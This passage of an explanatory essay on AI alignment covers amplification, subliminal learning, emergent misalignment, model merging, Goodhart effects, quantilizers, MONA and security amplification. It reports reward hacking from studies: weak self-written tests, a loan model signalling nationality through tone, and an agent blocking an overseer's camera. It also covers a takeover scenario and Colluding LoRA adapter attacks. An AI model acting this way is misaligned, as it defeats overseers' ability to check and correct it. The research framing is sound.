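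Yudkowsky's comparison with evolution supports the worry, because selection for reproductive fitness produced people with hundreds of other goals. Christiano replied that evolution made no attempt to prevent this. Developers can train on cases where the intended goal and its likely substitutes conflict, such as mazes with blue doors. They can also use an overseer nearly as intelligent as the agent and try to find out what the agent is thinking. Christiano compared training for corrigibility to breeding animals for docility, which he thought much easier than breeding them to care about some complicated goal.

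Christiano is right that evolution is a poor guide to how well a careful developer would do. But blue doors help only if someone has realised that colour might be the substitute. For substitutes nobody has thought of, his answer still depends on the overseer. It's also hard to tell whether the problem has occurred. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues believed that no existing system contained a dangerous mesa-optimiser, but they noted that "optimiser" had no precise general definition and that researchers had limited ability to interpret networks.

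### Does “aligned” keep its meaning as capacity grows?

Stuart Armstrong objected in *ALBA* that even a chain of agents whose goals never drift can end badly. A human, B₀, trains a reward r₁ for the first agent, A₁. A slower and more powerful version of that agent, B₁, then computes a reward r₂ for A₂, and so on. At best, these rewards approach r, which matches human happiness only in familiar circumstances. Eventually some agent Aₙ is powerful enough to take over, and does so with the full agreement of its overseer, Bₙ₋₁, because they have the same objective. Aₙ then pushes the world into circumstances where r no longer matches human happiness. Armstrong said one could place the error at Aₙ, A₁ or even B₀.

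Christiano replied that by "aligned at capacity c" he meant an agent that tries, with competence c, to do what people want on every input, not only on everyday ones. If it's clear to people that maximising r is worse for them than staying in control, and Bₙ₋₁ gives Aₙ that objective anyway, then Bₙ₋₁ has failed to do what people want, and this failure comes before the takeover. On this view, the agents need to pass on corrigibility, not a complete account of human values. Christiano thought one could sincerely try to help even an alien with a completely different kind of mind.

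Armstrong answered that people are easy to manipulate, so the core problem seemed to be finding out what they really want in strange circumstances. Manipulation affects corrigibility too. If the bakery's assistant decides which facts the owner sees, the owner may approve every plan without having any real control.

The two then narrowed their disagreement. Christiano said an ordinary supervised learner was basically trying to do what he wanted, though it might generalise catastrophically to new situations. Armstrong said this probably summarised his whole objection. Christiano considered such failures a general problem of making machine learning reliable, which researchers could treat separately from reward design. But his induction needs a solution to that problem, because corrigibility has to survive each time one model trains another. Researchers can study that step with existing models,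 although they have mostly tested simpler traits than corrigibility.

### Traits that travel through unrelated data

In the simplest kind of distillation, a student model learns only from a teacher's outputs. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that checking what those outputs are about can fail to control what the student learns, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the effect is produced and tests when it occurs.

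Cloud and colleagues instruct a teacher model to love cats and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then train a student model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without showing it the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may say "cat" more often than it did before training. They found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for four animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

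Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights W₀ alone and trains a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are the trained matrices, α sets the size of the change, and the rank r limits how complex the change can be. The researchers varied the rank and the system prompt, a general instruction that precedes each conversation, but all the training used Qwen's default prompt. The table shows how often Qwen's answers mentioned wolves after training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. The rate before training was 8.9%.

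| LoRA rank | Tested with the same prompt | Tested with an empty prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 10.8% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

The effect disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA. They didn't find it in Llama 3.1, and a preference for dolphins didn't transfer to Qwen. But when they used a prompt naming ChatGPT in both training and testing, up to 97.9% of Qwen's answers mentioned wolves.

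The paper's title overstates the finding if it means that only LoRA produces the effect. The most consistent results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it works. The evidence does show that the effect is fragile, but this is only partly reassuring, because a developer who trained the wolf-loving student with one prompt and tested it with another might conclude that it had not acquired the preference.

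The effect occurs with prose as well as numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students trained on a teacher's faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, and their preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the preference and by 18.1 points when it contradicted it. Filtering by content therefore wouldn't have stopped the transfer.

A trait can also pass through scores alone. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes student models trained by reinforcement learning on a language-model judge's scores. A student picks up the judge's trait if the judge tends to give higher scores to answers that would become more likely as the student moved towards that trait, even if the answers don't mention it. In ALBA, an agent similarly learns from its overseer's feedback.

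Transfer seems to depend on how similar the two models are. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* reports no detectable transfer when the judge had the same preference but was built on another model or from other data. According to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, the evidence for transfer through text is also limited to pairs that share a model, with mixed results for other pairs. The shared model works a little like the key in the exclusive-or example, because an output that looks meaningless to everyone else can affect a student built on the same model.

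Iterated amplification could easily meet this condition, because the overseer consists largely of copies of A[t] and developers would save a lot of training by starting A[t+1] from A[t]. They might block the hidden channel by starting each agent from a different base model, but this would take more training. Blocking it isn't obviously desirable, though, because a channel that carries a neutral trait like an affection for wolves might also carry a good overseer's dispositions. These experiments don't test whether corrigibility would pass through it.

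*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests that examining the teacher before using its data may still work, but developers would have to know what to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that several existing methods require knowing the trait in advance. The student may not even acquire the same trait as the teacher. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that training often raises related preferences, so a test for the teacher's exact preference can miss the change. Nief and colleagues similarly found that students of a wolf-loving teacher named the wolverine as their favourite animal.

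### Narrow training with broad effects

Even when developers can read all the training data, they may not predict what a model will learn from it. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that they found it in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance.

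The most informative control used the same insecure code but presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code alone doesn't explain the result. One explanation is that the model infers from the data what kind of author would write such answers, and then behaves like that author elsewhere.

Bad advice has a similar effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that incorrect advice caused more misalignment in GPT-4o than insecure code did, and that subtle errors caused slightly more than absurd ones. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the smaller model OLMo 3 7B gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before it was trained on wrong advice. After training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, it gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time.

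Different studies use different questions and judges, so their rates are hard to compare. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, applied one procedure to eight open models and thirteen datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and excluded test items from the same subject area as the training data. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. If a behaviour occurs at rate r before training and r′ afterwards, they define the shift as

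Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r)

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the model behaves badly every time. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, while the controls stayed near zero. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on capability tests, so part of its shift may reflect general damage. The researchers trained each combination of model and dataset only once.

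The two newest models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, had the smallest shifts. This could mean newer models are less susceptible to the effect, but Qwen has an unusual architecture, and the LoRA training may have changed too little of it. Gemma's shift averaged 0.079 but was 0.425 for deception. If Gemma had deceived in 60% of cases before training, a shift of that size would raise the rate to 77%.

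A single safety score can therefore describe a component poorly. The models that Domingues and colleagues trained on insecure code averaged zero on Betley's original eight questions, even though discrimination had increased. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in at least one behaviour. An engineer who chose between such models by that score alone wouldn't know which kinds of bad behaviour the chosen model had.

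Nadaf's experiments suggest that even the security-course control may not work in every model. In the open model Qwen2.5-14B, training on insecure code produced misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while training on the educational version produced them 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. In a separate experiment, Nadaf blocked a small set of internal directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one. Blocking them throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach. These are one author's results from one model, so they are limited evidence of how generally the method works.

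Developers have easier remedies, but these can hide the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three of them: mixing in harmless data, training the model afterwards on helpful and harmless answers, and inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts ask for the bad behaviour so that the model is less likely to adopt it generally. All three can make a model look safe on standard tests while it remains broadly misaligned in certain contexts, which can be hard to predict. Christiano's second remedy was meant to address this worst-case problem, which ordinary fine-tuning is enough to cause.

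For a developer who assembles systems from parts, this means that a safety result applies to a particular set of weights. Suppose the bakery buys a well-tested language model and fine-tunes it on a dispatcher's old messages, many of which give drivers subtly bad advice. The tests are now weak evidence of how the model will behave, even on questions unrelated to driving.

### Merging the weights of safe models

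Developers can also combine models without further training. In the simplest form of model merging, they take two models with the same architecture and average each pair of corresponding weights:

θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

Merging models by averaging their weights takes little compute, and it comes closer than most methods to joining safe learned parts directly. But averaging two models' weights isn't the same as averaging their behaviour. Suppose a tiny network has two weights, a and b, and produces harm in proportion to a × b. One model has a = 2 and b = 0, the other has a = 0 and b = 2, and neither does any harm. The averaged model has a = 1 and b = 1, so it does harm. Real networks multiply many layers of weights together, so averaging doesn't guarantee that a merged model is as safe as the models it came from.

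Merging can still work well in practice. *BYOL* (2026) describes models that learned Chichewa and Māori, languages with relatively little training text. Fine-tuning made Gemma-3 worse on English tests of bias and toxicity. Merging the fine-tuned model with the original brought its scores close to the original's while keeping much of the new language ability. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) also cites work in which merging improved safety. Given these results, it is unreasonable to assume that merging is always harmful, but fixed tests give little evidence of how a merged model responds to an attacker who adapts to its defences.

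Other results are less encouraging. *AlignMerge* (2025) reports "a small but important set of failure modes" when developers merge weights without special precautions. Some of the merged models' answers had moved away from those of the safer parent without being toxic enough for a classifier to flag. The same two parents can also produce a safer or less safe model depending on how they are merged. *SafeMERGE* (2025) compares simple averaging with TIES, a method that tries to resolve conflicts between the changes made to each model. TIES improved safety in one experiment with Llama-2, but elsewhere it reduced performance and sometimes made the model more harmful.

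Developers sometimes merge a fine-tuned model back towards its base model, which hasn't had safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that merging lowered scores on a toxicity test to about the level of the base model, while scores for hazardous knowledge barely changed. It argues that a merged model is inherently at least as safe as the base model. The measurements are consistent with that claim for the models tested, but the two-weight example shows that the claim isn't true in general.

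Testing every merged model would avoid relying on such assumptions, but *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that merged models may behave unsafely in ways that none of their parts did, and that nobody can test all possible inputs. There are also many combinations to test. A public library with 100 compatible LoRA adapters, the small additions that LoRA training produces, offers 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) shows that an attacker can make adapters that appear harmless individually but weaken a model's safety when a user merges a particular set of them. The library could miss this attack even if it tested each adapter before publishing it.

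## Search and planning with an imperfect evaluator

Suppose training has gone well, and the bakery has a model whose real goal is to score delivery plans as the owner would. The model is used with two simpler components, a generator and a search. The generator makes plans by randomly shuffling the stops, departure times and parking places. The search uses the model to score 1,000 of these plans and returns the one with the highest score. The model's training data contained no plan in which the van parks on School Lane at half past eight, when children are arriving. The model gives such a plan a higher score for the shorter walk to the shop door but doesn't take the children into account. About three in a thousand plans have the van park there at that time, and they get the highest scores.

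All three components would probably pass separate tests. The generator isn't biased towards School Lane, the model is badly wrong about only three plans in a thousand, and the search correctly returns the highest-scoring plan. A driver who took one plan directly from the generator would park on School Lane 0.3% of the time. With the search attached, the driver would park there in about 95% of runs, because about 95% of lists of 1,000 plans contain at least one that parks on School Lane.

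In the rota tournament, the agents saw only pairs of numbers, so they lacked the information to act on their good intentions. Here the evaluator, which scores the candidate plans, reads every plan in full and is aligned with the owner. Its rare mistakes still determine the outcome, because a search for high scores also selects plans that the evaluator overrates.

### How much of a winning score is error

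Let V be a plan's true value and X the evaluator's error. The search sees only their sum:

U = V + X

Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then U has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning plan scores about 4.6. V and X contribute equally to the sum, so about 2.3 of that score is error.

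The search is still worth running in this case. Random plans have an average value of 0, while the winner averages 2.3 and searching on V directly would average 3.2. The evaluator's errors average zero over all plans, but it overrates the winning plan by 2.3 on average, and testing it on random plans wouldn't reveal this. If the errors were three times as widely spread, the winner would score about 10.3 but have a true value of only about 1.0.

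The model assumes that the evaluator's error is independent of a plan's value. Under that assumption, choosing a high score can't make the average result worse than choosing at random. The assumption fails on School Lane, where the same parking place raises the score and lowers the value, so each extra plan the search examines makes a bad outcome more likely.

Even independent errors can make a search useless if very large ones are common enough. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the errors above 4 are also above 5. Suppose instead that the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for every x above 1. Then about 51% of the errors above 4 are also above 5. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the plans' true values are still normal, the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans has an average true value of about 0.4,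 and the highest-scoring of a million has about 0.04. The wider search does worse because extreme errors are much more common than extremely good plans.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). They select every candidate that scores above a threshold, then raise the threshold without limit. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the selected candidates approaches the average over all candidates. If the error's tail instead shrinks faster than any exponential, and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected candidates grows without limit.

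They also tested two reward models, which developers train to score a language model's answers. When one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, the scores were roughly normally distributed. The researchers then searched for high-scoring text, using a faster version of a method for getting past a model's safety training. The best text scored only modestly above average, and Llama would almost never have written it. If Llama produced it 1% of the time, the average score would rise by less than 0.03.

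This is some evidence against extreme errors, at least in the small reward models of 2024. But light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors, and Kwa and colleagues accept that error and value are probably not independent in practice. An evaluator whose scores are capped at ten can't have a heavy tail, but it could still give School Lane a ten.

### Why AlphaZero's search works so well

AlphaZero plays chess, shogi and Go with a neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate, v, of the final result. Before each move, the program runs a short tree search that mostly explores moves the network rates highly and uses v to score the positions where it stops. The search usually chooses better moves than the network would alone. Training then moves the network's probabilities towards the search's choices and v towards the actual result (+1 for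 a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss). The next search uses the improved network, so it in effect looks further ahead.

This search also exploits the evaluator's errors by heading towards positions that the network overrates. But AlphaZero then plays the game to the end and loses, and training lowers the estimate. Training is therefore most likely to correct the errors that the search is most likely to exploit. The bakery gets part of this benefit. If the planner chooses a road because the model underestimated its travel time, the van arrives late and the makers can correct the model. But a danger to children might not appear in the trip records until there was an accident.

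The exact score is what Yudkowsky, in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, credited with keeping such a program aligned. Christiano saw the loop itself as a model for amplification:

network[t+1] = Train(Search(network[t]))

AlphaZero's training loop has the same form as A[t+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[t])), but it is unclear what replaces the rules of the game in Christiano's scheme. In a 2018 discussion of the scheme, one participant observed that if AlphaZero has an H at all, it is a fixed calculation. It has access to the whole board, scores every finished game correctly and needs no help from A. A human overseer often sees only what the assistants provide, and relies on their answers to judge the result. The participant suggested building a version of AlphaZero without some of these advantages to see whether it became unstable. This could show how much the loop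 depends on an exact score.

### A tree search in stages

Dai asked in the same discussion how amplification could match reinforcement learning on problems people solve by creative insight, since people often can't say what led them to the answer. Christiano replied that if one didn't care about alignment, the amplification step could include an exponential search. Dai thought this would be impossibly slow. Another participant then proposed doing the search in stages.

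The example problem is to find a string s of zeros and ones for which F(s, t) = 1, where F is a fixed rule and t changes from one problem to the next. There are 1,024 possible strings of length ten and about 1.1 trillion of length forty. To give the scheme some illustrative lengths:

1. Amplify A[0] so that it searches all 1,024 strings of length ten.
2. Distil A[1] from many solved problems. To be fast, A[1] has to learn which branches of the tree are rarely worth searching.
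3. Amplify A[1] to solve problems of length twenty, skipping those branches, and distil A[2] from the results.
4. Repeat with longer strings.

Suppose A[1] learns to discard enough branches that an average of 1.2 remain at each step instead of two. A search of length twenty then reaches about 38 complete strings instead of about a million. At length forty, it reaches about 1,470 instead of 1.1 trillion.

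Dai doubted that H could use what the agent had learned. Suppose the agent has discovered that the first bit of s is almost always 1 when t contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. H needs a string one bit longer than the agent can handle, so H asks one copy for a solution that starts with 0 and another for a solution that starts with 1. H has now fixed the only bit that the discovery concerns, so both searches take the full time. H can't use the discovery better without knowing about it.

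The other participant suggested that H first ask how likely a search from each beginning is to succeed. The agent can learn to answer this without explaining how it knows, much as AlphaZero's network produces v. H then searches the more promising branch first, which shortens the average search but not the worst case. Dai asked about a different kind of heuristic, such as an algorithm that produces a list of guesses from t. The participant replied that the scheme might not need every heuristic, and that a capable enough agent might apply such an algorithm directly to longer strings, but wasn't sure this fully solved the problem.

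Staging might therefore make the search practical, but in this problem F is exact, like the rules of Go. If F is instead a model's rating of a delivery plan, the agent learns to predict which beginnings lead to plans that the model will rate highly, and some of those beginnings lead to School Lane. Christiano thought the hard part was still to include such a search without introducing harmful optimisation.

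One alternative is to search less. The participant who proposed the stages also described a search that uses only heuristics that people can put into words and stops after a limited effort, even if it has found no good solution. Dai worried that such a system would lose to agents that had developed their own heuristics without these limits.

### Quantilizers

Taylor's quantilizer (2016) is a precise way to search less. It starts with a trusted distribution γ over possible actions, such as the probability that an experienced dispatcher would choose each plan. It ranks the actions by expected utility, which for the bakery would be the evaluator's score, and samples from the top fraction q of the distribution. If q is 1, it chooses exactly as the dispatcher would, and as q approaches 0 it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

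Confining the choice to a fraction q of the distribution can multiply the probability of any action by at most 1/q. If P is the quantilizer's distribution and c(a) is the harm that action a causes, which is never negative, then

Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a)

This is true for every such measure of harm, so nobody has to know in advance which plans are harmful. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the limit as 10 times the expected harm of relying on γ when q is 0.1, and 100 times when q is 0.01. No strategy within the same limit achieves a higher expected utility.

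The next table applies this to a list of 1,000 plans. The middle column uses the earlier model with normally distributed values and errors. The last column is for a case where three School Lane plans have the highest scores instead.

| How the system chooses | Average true value in the normal model | Chance of School Lane |
|---|---|---|
| Any plan at random | 0 | 0.3% |
| At random from the top 10% | 1.2 | 3% |
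| At random from the top 1% | 1.9 | 30% |
| The highest score | 2.3 | 100% |

Sampling from the top tenth gives about half the benefit of the full search with about a thirtieth of the risk.

Developers more often keep a trained model close to its starting point by penalising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the average difference between two distributions. This gives much weaker protection than a quantilizer. If a new policy raises the probability of one disastrous action from one in a billion to one in a thousand, the action becomes a million times as likely, but the divergence is only about 0.013. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could make the action at most a hundred times as likely. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

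A quantilizer is less useful when good actions are rare. If only one string of length forty satisfies F, and γ treats all strings alike, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in 1.1 trillion to find it reliably. The guarantee then allows expected harm to rise by a factor of 1.1 trillion. The choice of γ is also a problem. If the dispatcher's ordinary plans are already dangerous, ten times their expected harm may be unacceptable. If a model predicts the dispatcher almost perfectly, it may put nearly all the probability on one plan, which leaves the quantilizer few plans to choose from.

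MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose the dispatcher leaves out the driver's break on one morning in ten, independently each day, and this does harm only when it happens five mornings in a row. Harm then occurs in an average of one five-day week in 100,000. If the plans without breaks fill the top tenth of the scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses one every morning. This makes a missed break 10 times as likely each morning, which is within the limit, but it makes a harmful week 100,000 times as likely, because the five factors of 10 multiply. The bakery could restore the limit by choosing a whole week's plans at once, but it would have to know how long the harm takes to build up.

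### MONA: removing the reward for long plans

Training is also a search. When a task has many steps, an agent may learn to use early steps to make later rewards easier to get, even if each step looks acceptable to the overseer. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking and proposes a way to remove the incentive for it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its immediate reward plus the rewards it can expect later. Under MONA, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, the agent maximises only

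r_I + r_A

Here r_I is the immediate reward for an action, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without observing what it leads to. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal model to prove that this removes the agent's incentive to control later states and rewards. ALBA relied on immediate feedback for a similar reason. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets now, for example by misleading the overseer about the action.

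The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much they covered. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests so simple that bad code could pass them. Its measured reward was high, but its code did poorly on better, held-back tests. Trained with the same rewards, the MONA model had a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

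The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made its decision from the rewritten text alone. By design, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A second model penalised any reference to nationality. The ordinarily trained model avoided these penalties but learned to convey nationality through tone. In one example, it described an English applicant's finances more sceptically than a Welsh applicant's identical finances. The MONA model got roughly the best score possible without nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

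The third experiment took place in a small grid world, where the agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera watched the hole and ended the episode when it saw a box go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera's view and collected the reward for both boxes, but the MONA agent didn't. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's estimates, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but the researchers could still find a planning distance at which it performed well without blocking the camera.

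MONA's protection depends on how the overseer forms its approval. In one version of the loan experiment, approval depended on a frozen model's decision after it read the rewritten application. The hidden signals returned, because a rewrite that signalled nationality to the frozen model now earned more approval. Feedback from results improved AlphaZero's evaluator, because the goal in Go is to win, but it made this one worse, because the loan results rewarded the use of nationality.

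Keeping results out of the approval may also stop an agent from learning good actions that its overseer doesn't recognize. Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because the overseer has to see some merit in a move before the agent gets credit for it. They thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and proposed it for much more capable ones.

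MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The School Lane plan is another one-step case, since the evaluator judges the plan as a whole. An overseer who overlooks the children would still approve it under MONA.

The experiments show that training can exploit gaps in a language model's judgement, at least in settings the researchers built for the purpose. They don't show how quickly a learned evaluator fails when a finished system generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The text search by Kwa and colleagues is closer to that case, but it tested one reward model on text that a language model would almost never write. A planner that proposes plausible plans could find quite different errors.

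### How good the evaluator has to be

Quantilizers limit how hard a system searches, and MONA limits which rewards it searches for. A system that needs extensive search still needs an evaluator that stays reliable under that search, and a low error rate may not be enough. Suppose the evaluator badly overrates one plan in a million. A search through 1,000 random plans includes such a plan about 0.1% of the time, but a search through a billion includes about a thousand of them. The bakery would have to check about three million random plans and find no such error to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in a million.

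Planners also usually concentrate on changes that raise the score, which can lead them to an overrated plan much sooner than random search would. Whether the evaluator is good enough therefore depends on how hard its errors are for such a search to find, and testing random plans can't establish that. Christiano hoped security amplification would make these errors hard enough to find that aligned agents could safely act as the evaluator for an extensive search.

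## Security amplification: making bad inputs harder to find

In October 2016 Christiano proposed measuring a policy's security by how hard it is to find an input on which it behaves badly. A policy is anything that turns inputs into outputs, such as an evaluator that scores delivery plans. Behaving badly means something like failing to do even roughly what its users want. Security amplification uses a policy A to build another policy, A⁺, for which bad inputs are much harder to find. Christiano pictured A running for a second and A⁺ for a day, so A⁺ can call A thousands of times.

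He measured how hard bad inputs are to find instead of how often they occur. This matters because attackers don't pick inputs at random. Suppose the bakery's evaluator gives top marks to any plan containing the note "the owner has already approved this". Hardly any random plan contains the note, but a dishonest supplier might think of it within an hour.

Security is also different from reliability. A vote among copies of A can remove independent mistakes, which is the aim of a separate method called reliability amplification. But a vote doesn't help if every copy reads the supplier's note, because they all approve the plan.

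### Why the gain has to multiply

Suppose an attack on A takes one unit of effort. Ten rounds of amplification raise that to 1,024 units if each round doubles it, but only to 11 if each round adds one unit. Christiano wanted the difficulty to multiply with each round, because otherwise reaching a very high level of security would take an unrealistic number of rounds. He acknowledged that difficulty isn't a single number, and asked only that some notion of it grow multiplicatively.

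A wide search tests an evaluator much as an attacker would, because it favors plans that the evaluator overrates. Suppose a search has to examine about 1,000 plans to find one that fools the evaluator. If each round of amplification doubled that number, twenty rounds would raise it to about a billion, and a search through a million plans would have about a 0.1% chance of finding one. If each round only added 1,000 plans, twenty rounds would raise it to 21,000, and the same search would find dozens.

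Security amplification could let a weak aligned agent score the results of an extensive search. The agent doesn't need to be as capable as the search, as long as finding its mistakes takes more computation than the search has available. Christiano considered this one of the most plausible ways to get the benefits of extensive search without compromising alignment.

Developers would have to distil a fast model after each round. If every A⁺ makes 1,000 calls to the version before it, ten rounds without distillation take 10³⁰ calls to the original A. But distillation needs informed oversight, so security amplification doesn't remove the need for that oversight.

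The starting policy also has to be fairly secure. A⁺ calls A many times, so if A often fails on ordinary questions, some of those calls will almost certainly go wrong. Christiano thought humans were secure enough to start from, because one can set up a human decision process that other people can't reliably exploit.

Even then, the method removes only the flaws that came from the human. A model that imitates a person inherits that person's weaknesses, and training adds more. The model may also be unable to represent a fully secure policy. Suppose an attacker can always find some training flaw by trying 10,000 inputs. If the attacker initially needs to try 1,000 inputs and each round doubles that number, it rises to 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000, then stays at 10,000 however many rounds follow. The actual limit may be low. Yudkowsky thinks that trained components have irregularities close to ordinary-looking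 inputs, and that a system under heavy optimisation will produce the unusual inputs that expose them.

### Meta-execution, step by step

Christiano proposed meta-execution, in which no copy of A sees the whole input or the whole chain of reasoning. Suppose a shop sends the bakery the message "Don't come before eight, the yard gate is locked."

1. The copy at the top gets the task "adjust tomorrow's route to take account of message M". M is a label, and the copy doesn't see the text behind it.
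2. Other copies divide M into words. Each word goes to its own copy, which sees that word and answers questions about it.
3. Further copies build up the meaning from those answers. One of them might work with "place X has property Y until time Z", where each letter is another label.
4. The top copy asks whether the message rules out any delivery times. It learns that one shop can't take bread before eight, which is enough to change the route.

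Most copies therefore see input that depends on both the original message and how other copies have processed it. An attacker controls only the message, and also has to overcome the copies' efforts to avoid passing one another anything they couldn't handle safely.

Christiano tried the idea on three kinds of bad input and claimed only that meta-execution could plausibly handle them.

### A phrase that breaks the agent

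Suppose A fails completely whenever it sees the words "not playing solitaire", or even thinks of them, and nobody knows about this flaw. The amplified system has to work without discovering the flaw, because the method is meant to protect agents of modest ability against smarter attackers.

Under meta-execution, three different copies each see one of the three words, and another copy works with something like "person X is not doing activity Y". The system can therefore use the sentence without any copy reading the phrase.

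The copies still write messages to one another, and an attacker could try to make one of them write the phrase. Christiano suggested that the copies randomly vary their wording. If a copy has ten equally good choices for each of the three words, it writes the phrase in one of every thousand messages on average. A job with a million such messages would still produce it about a thousand times, so he hoped to add reliability amplification to handle the occasional failures. If the fatal phrase were as common as "one more", he would consider A too insecure to use as a starting point.

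An attacker might do better by choosing the subject. In a long discussion of people who have given up card games, the ten choices for each word may shrink to two, and the phrase then appears one time in eight. Random wording protects A only to the extent that the copies have other ways to say the same thing.

Dividing every message into single words would take a lot of computation, but Christiano thought the system could do it in rounds. The first round can divide a thousand-word message into sentences, and a later round can help the system handle sentences more safely by dividing them into words.

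### Arguments that convince when they shouldn't

Careful handling of words doesn't help with a bad argument that persuades people, because someone eventually has to judge it. Meta-execution would have the copies judge the argument in a more abstract form, by asking questions such as "does conclusion X follow from premises Y and Z?" Christiano believed that people could devise procedures that were at least slightly abstract and more accurate than their direct intuitions, but he thought this was largely an empirical question.

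He also needed to define when an argument has convinced someone improperly. He suggested calling an evaluation incorrect if the person, after fully understanding how they reached it, wouldn't think the argument should have persuaded them.

Suppose a consultant persuades the bakery's owner to cancel the van's insurance. The van has had no accident in five years, and the premium costs more than all its small repairs. A copy then reads an abstract record of the owner's reasoning: "estimated future losses from past losses, then compared them with the premium". The copy may notice more easily from this record that the owner never considered how large a rare loss could be.

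If the mistake is inside a single step, another round of amplification can examine that step more closely. The harder case is when the agent reads an accurate record of the steps and is wrong about whether they justify the conclusion. This could happen again when the agent reviews that judgement, and so on. Let C₀ mean that an argument convinces the agent. Let Cₙ₊₁ mean that the agent reads an abstract record of its evaluation at level n and thinks it was right to be convinced. Christiano worried about a bad argument for which C₀, C₁, C₂ and all the later statements are true. He called this a fixed point. If an attacker can find such an argument with effort F, then after any number of rounds

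difficulty of attack ≤ F

Once the difficulty reaches F, repeated doubling doesn't help. Christiano found it hard to construct a plausible example, and he wasn't sure an argument should be called unreasonable if it remained convincing under such careful examination.

Suppose the owner in the insurance case sincerely believes that five safe years guarantee a sixth. The record reads "inferred next year's safety from five safe years", and the owner approves that inference. When asked whether this approval was justified, the owner applies the same rule and says yes. Because the same agent judges every level, a false rule it trusts can go undetected at all of them.

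Christiano could answer that the owner has made an ordinary mistake and nobody has exploited a vulnerability. But a consultant who knows about the false rule can use it to get the insurance cancelled, and the van is uninsured either way.

### Intuitions that nobody can take apart

A person may answer a question in twenty seconds and be unable to give reasons or say anything more about the answer. Most such answers may be right, but an attacker could build a case that depends on a wrong one. In Christiano's example, a person considers a thought experiment about simulations and torture, panics, and gives an irrational answer.

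He suggested asking the question in many random variants and comparing the answers with answers to similar questions. Other copies could look for reasons intuition might be unreliable in this kind of case. The system could also treat a strong reaction as evidence, but not as conclusive.

Varying the question helps if only certain wordings trigger the flaw. But if the intuition itself is wrong, every version may get the same wrong answer. As with the fixed point, Christiano was unsure at the time whether "vulnerability" was the right word.

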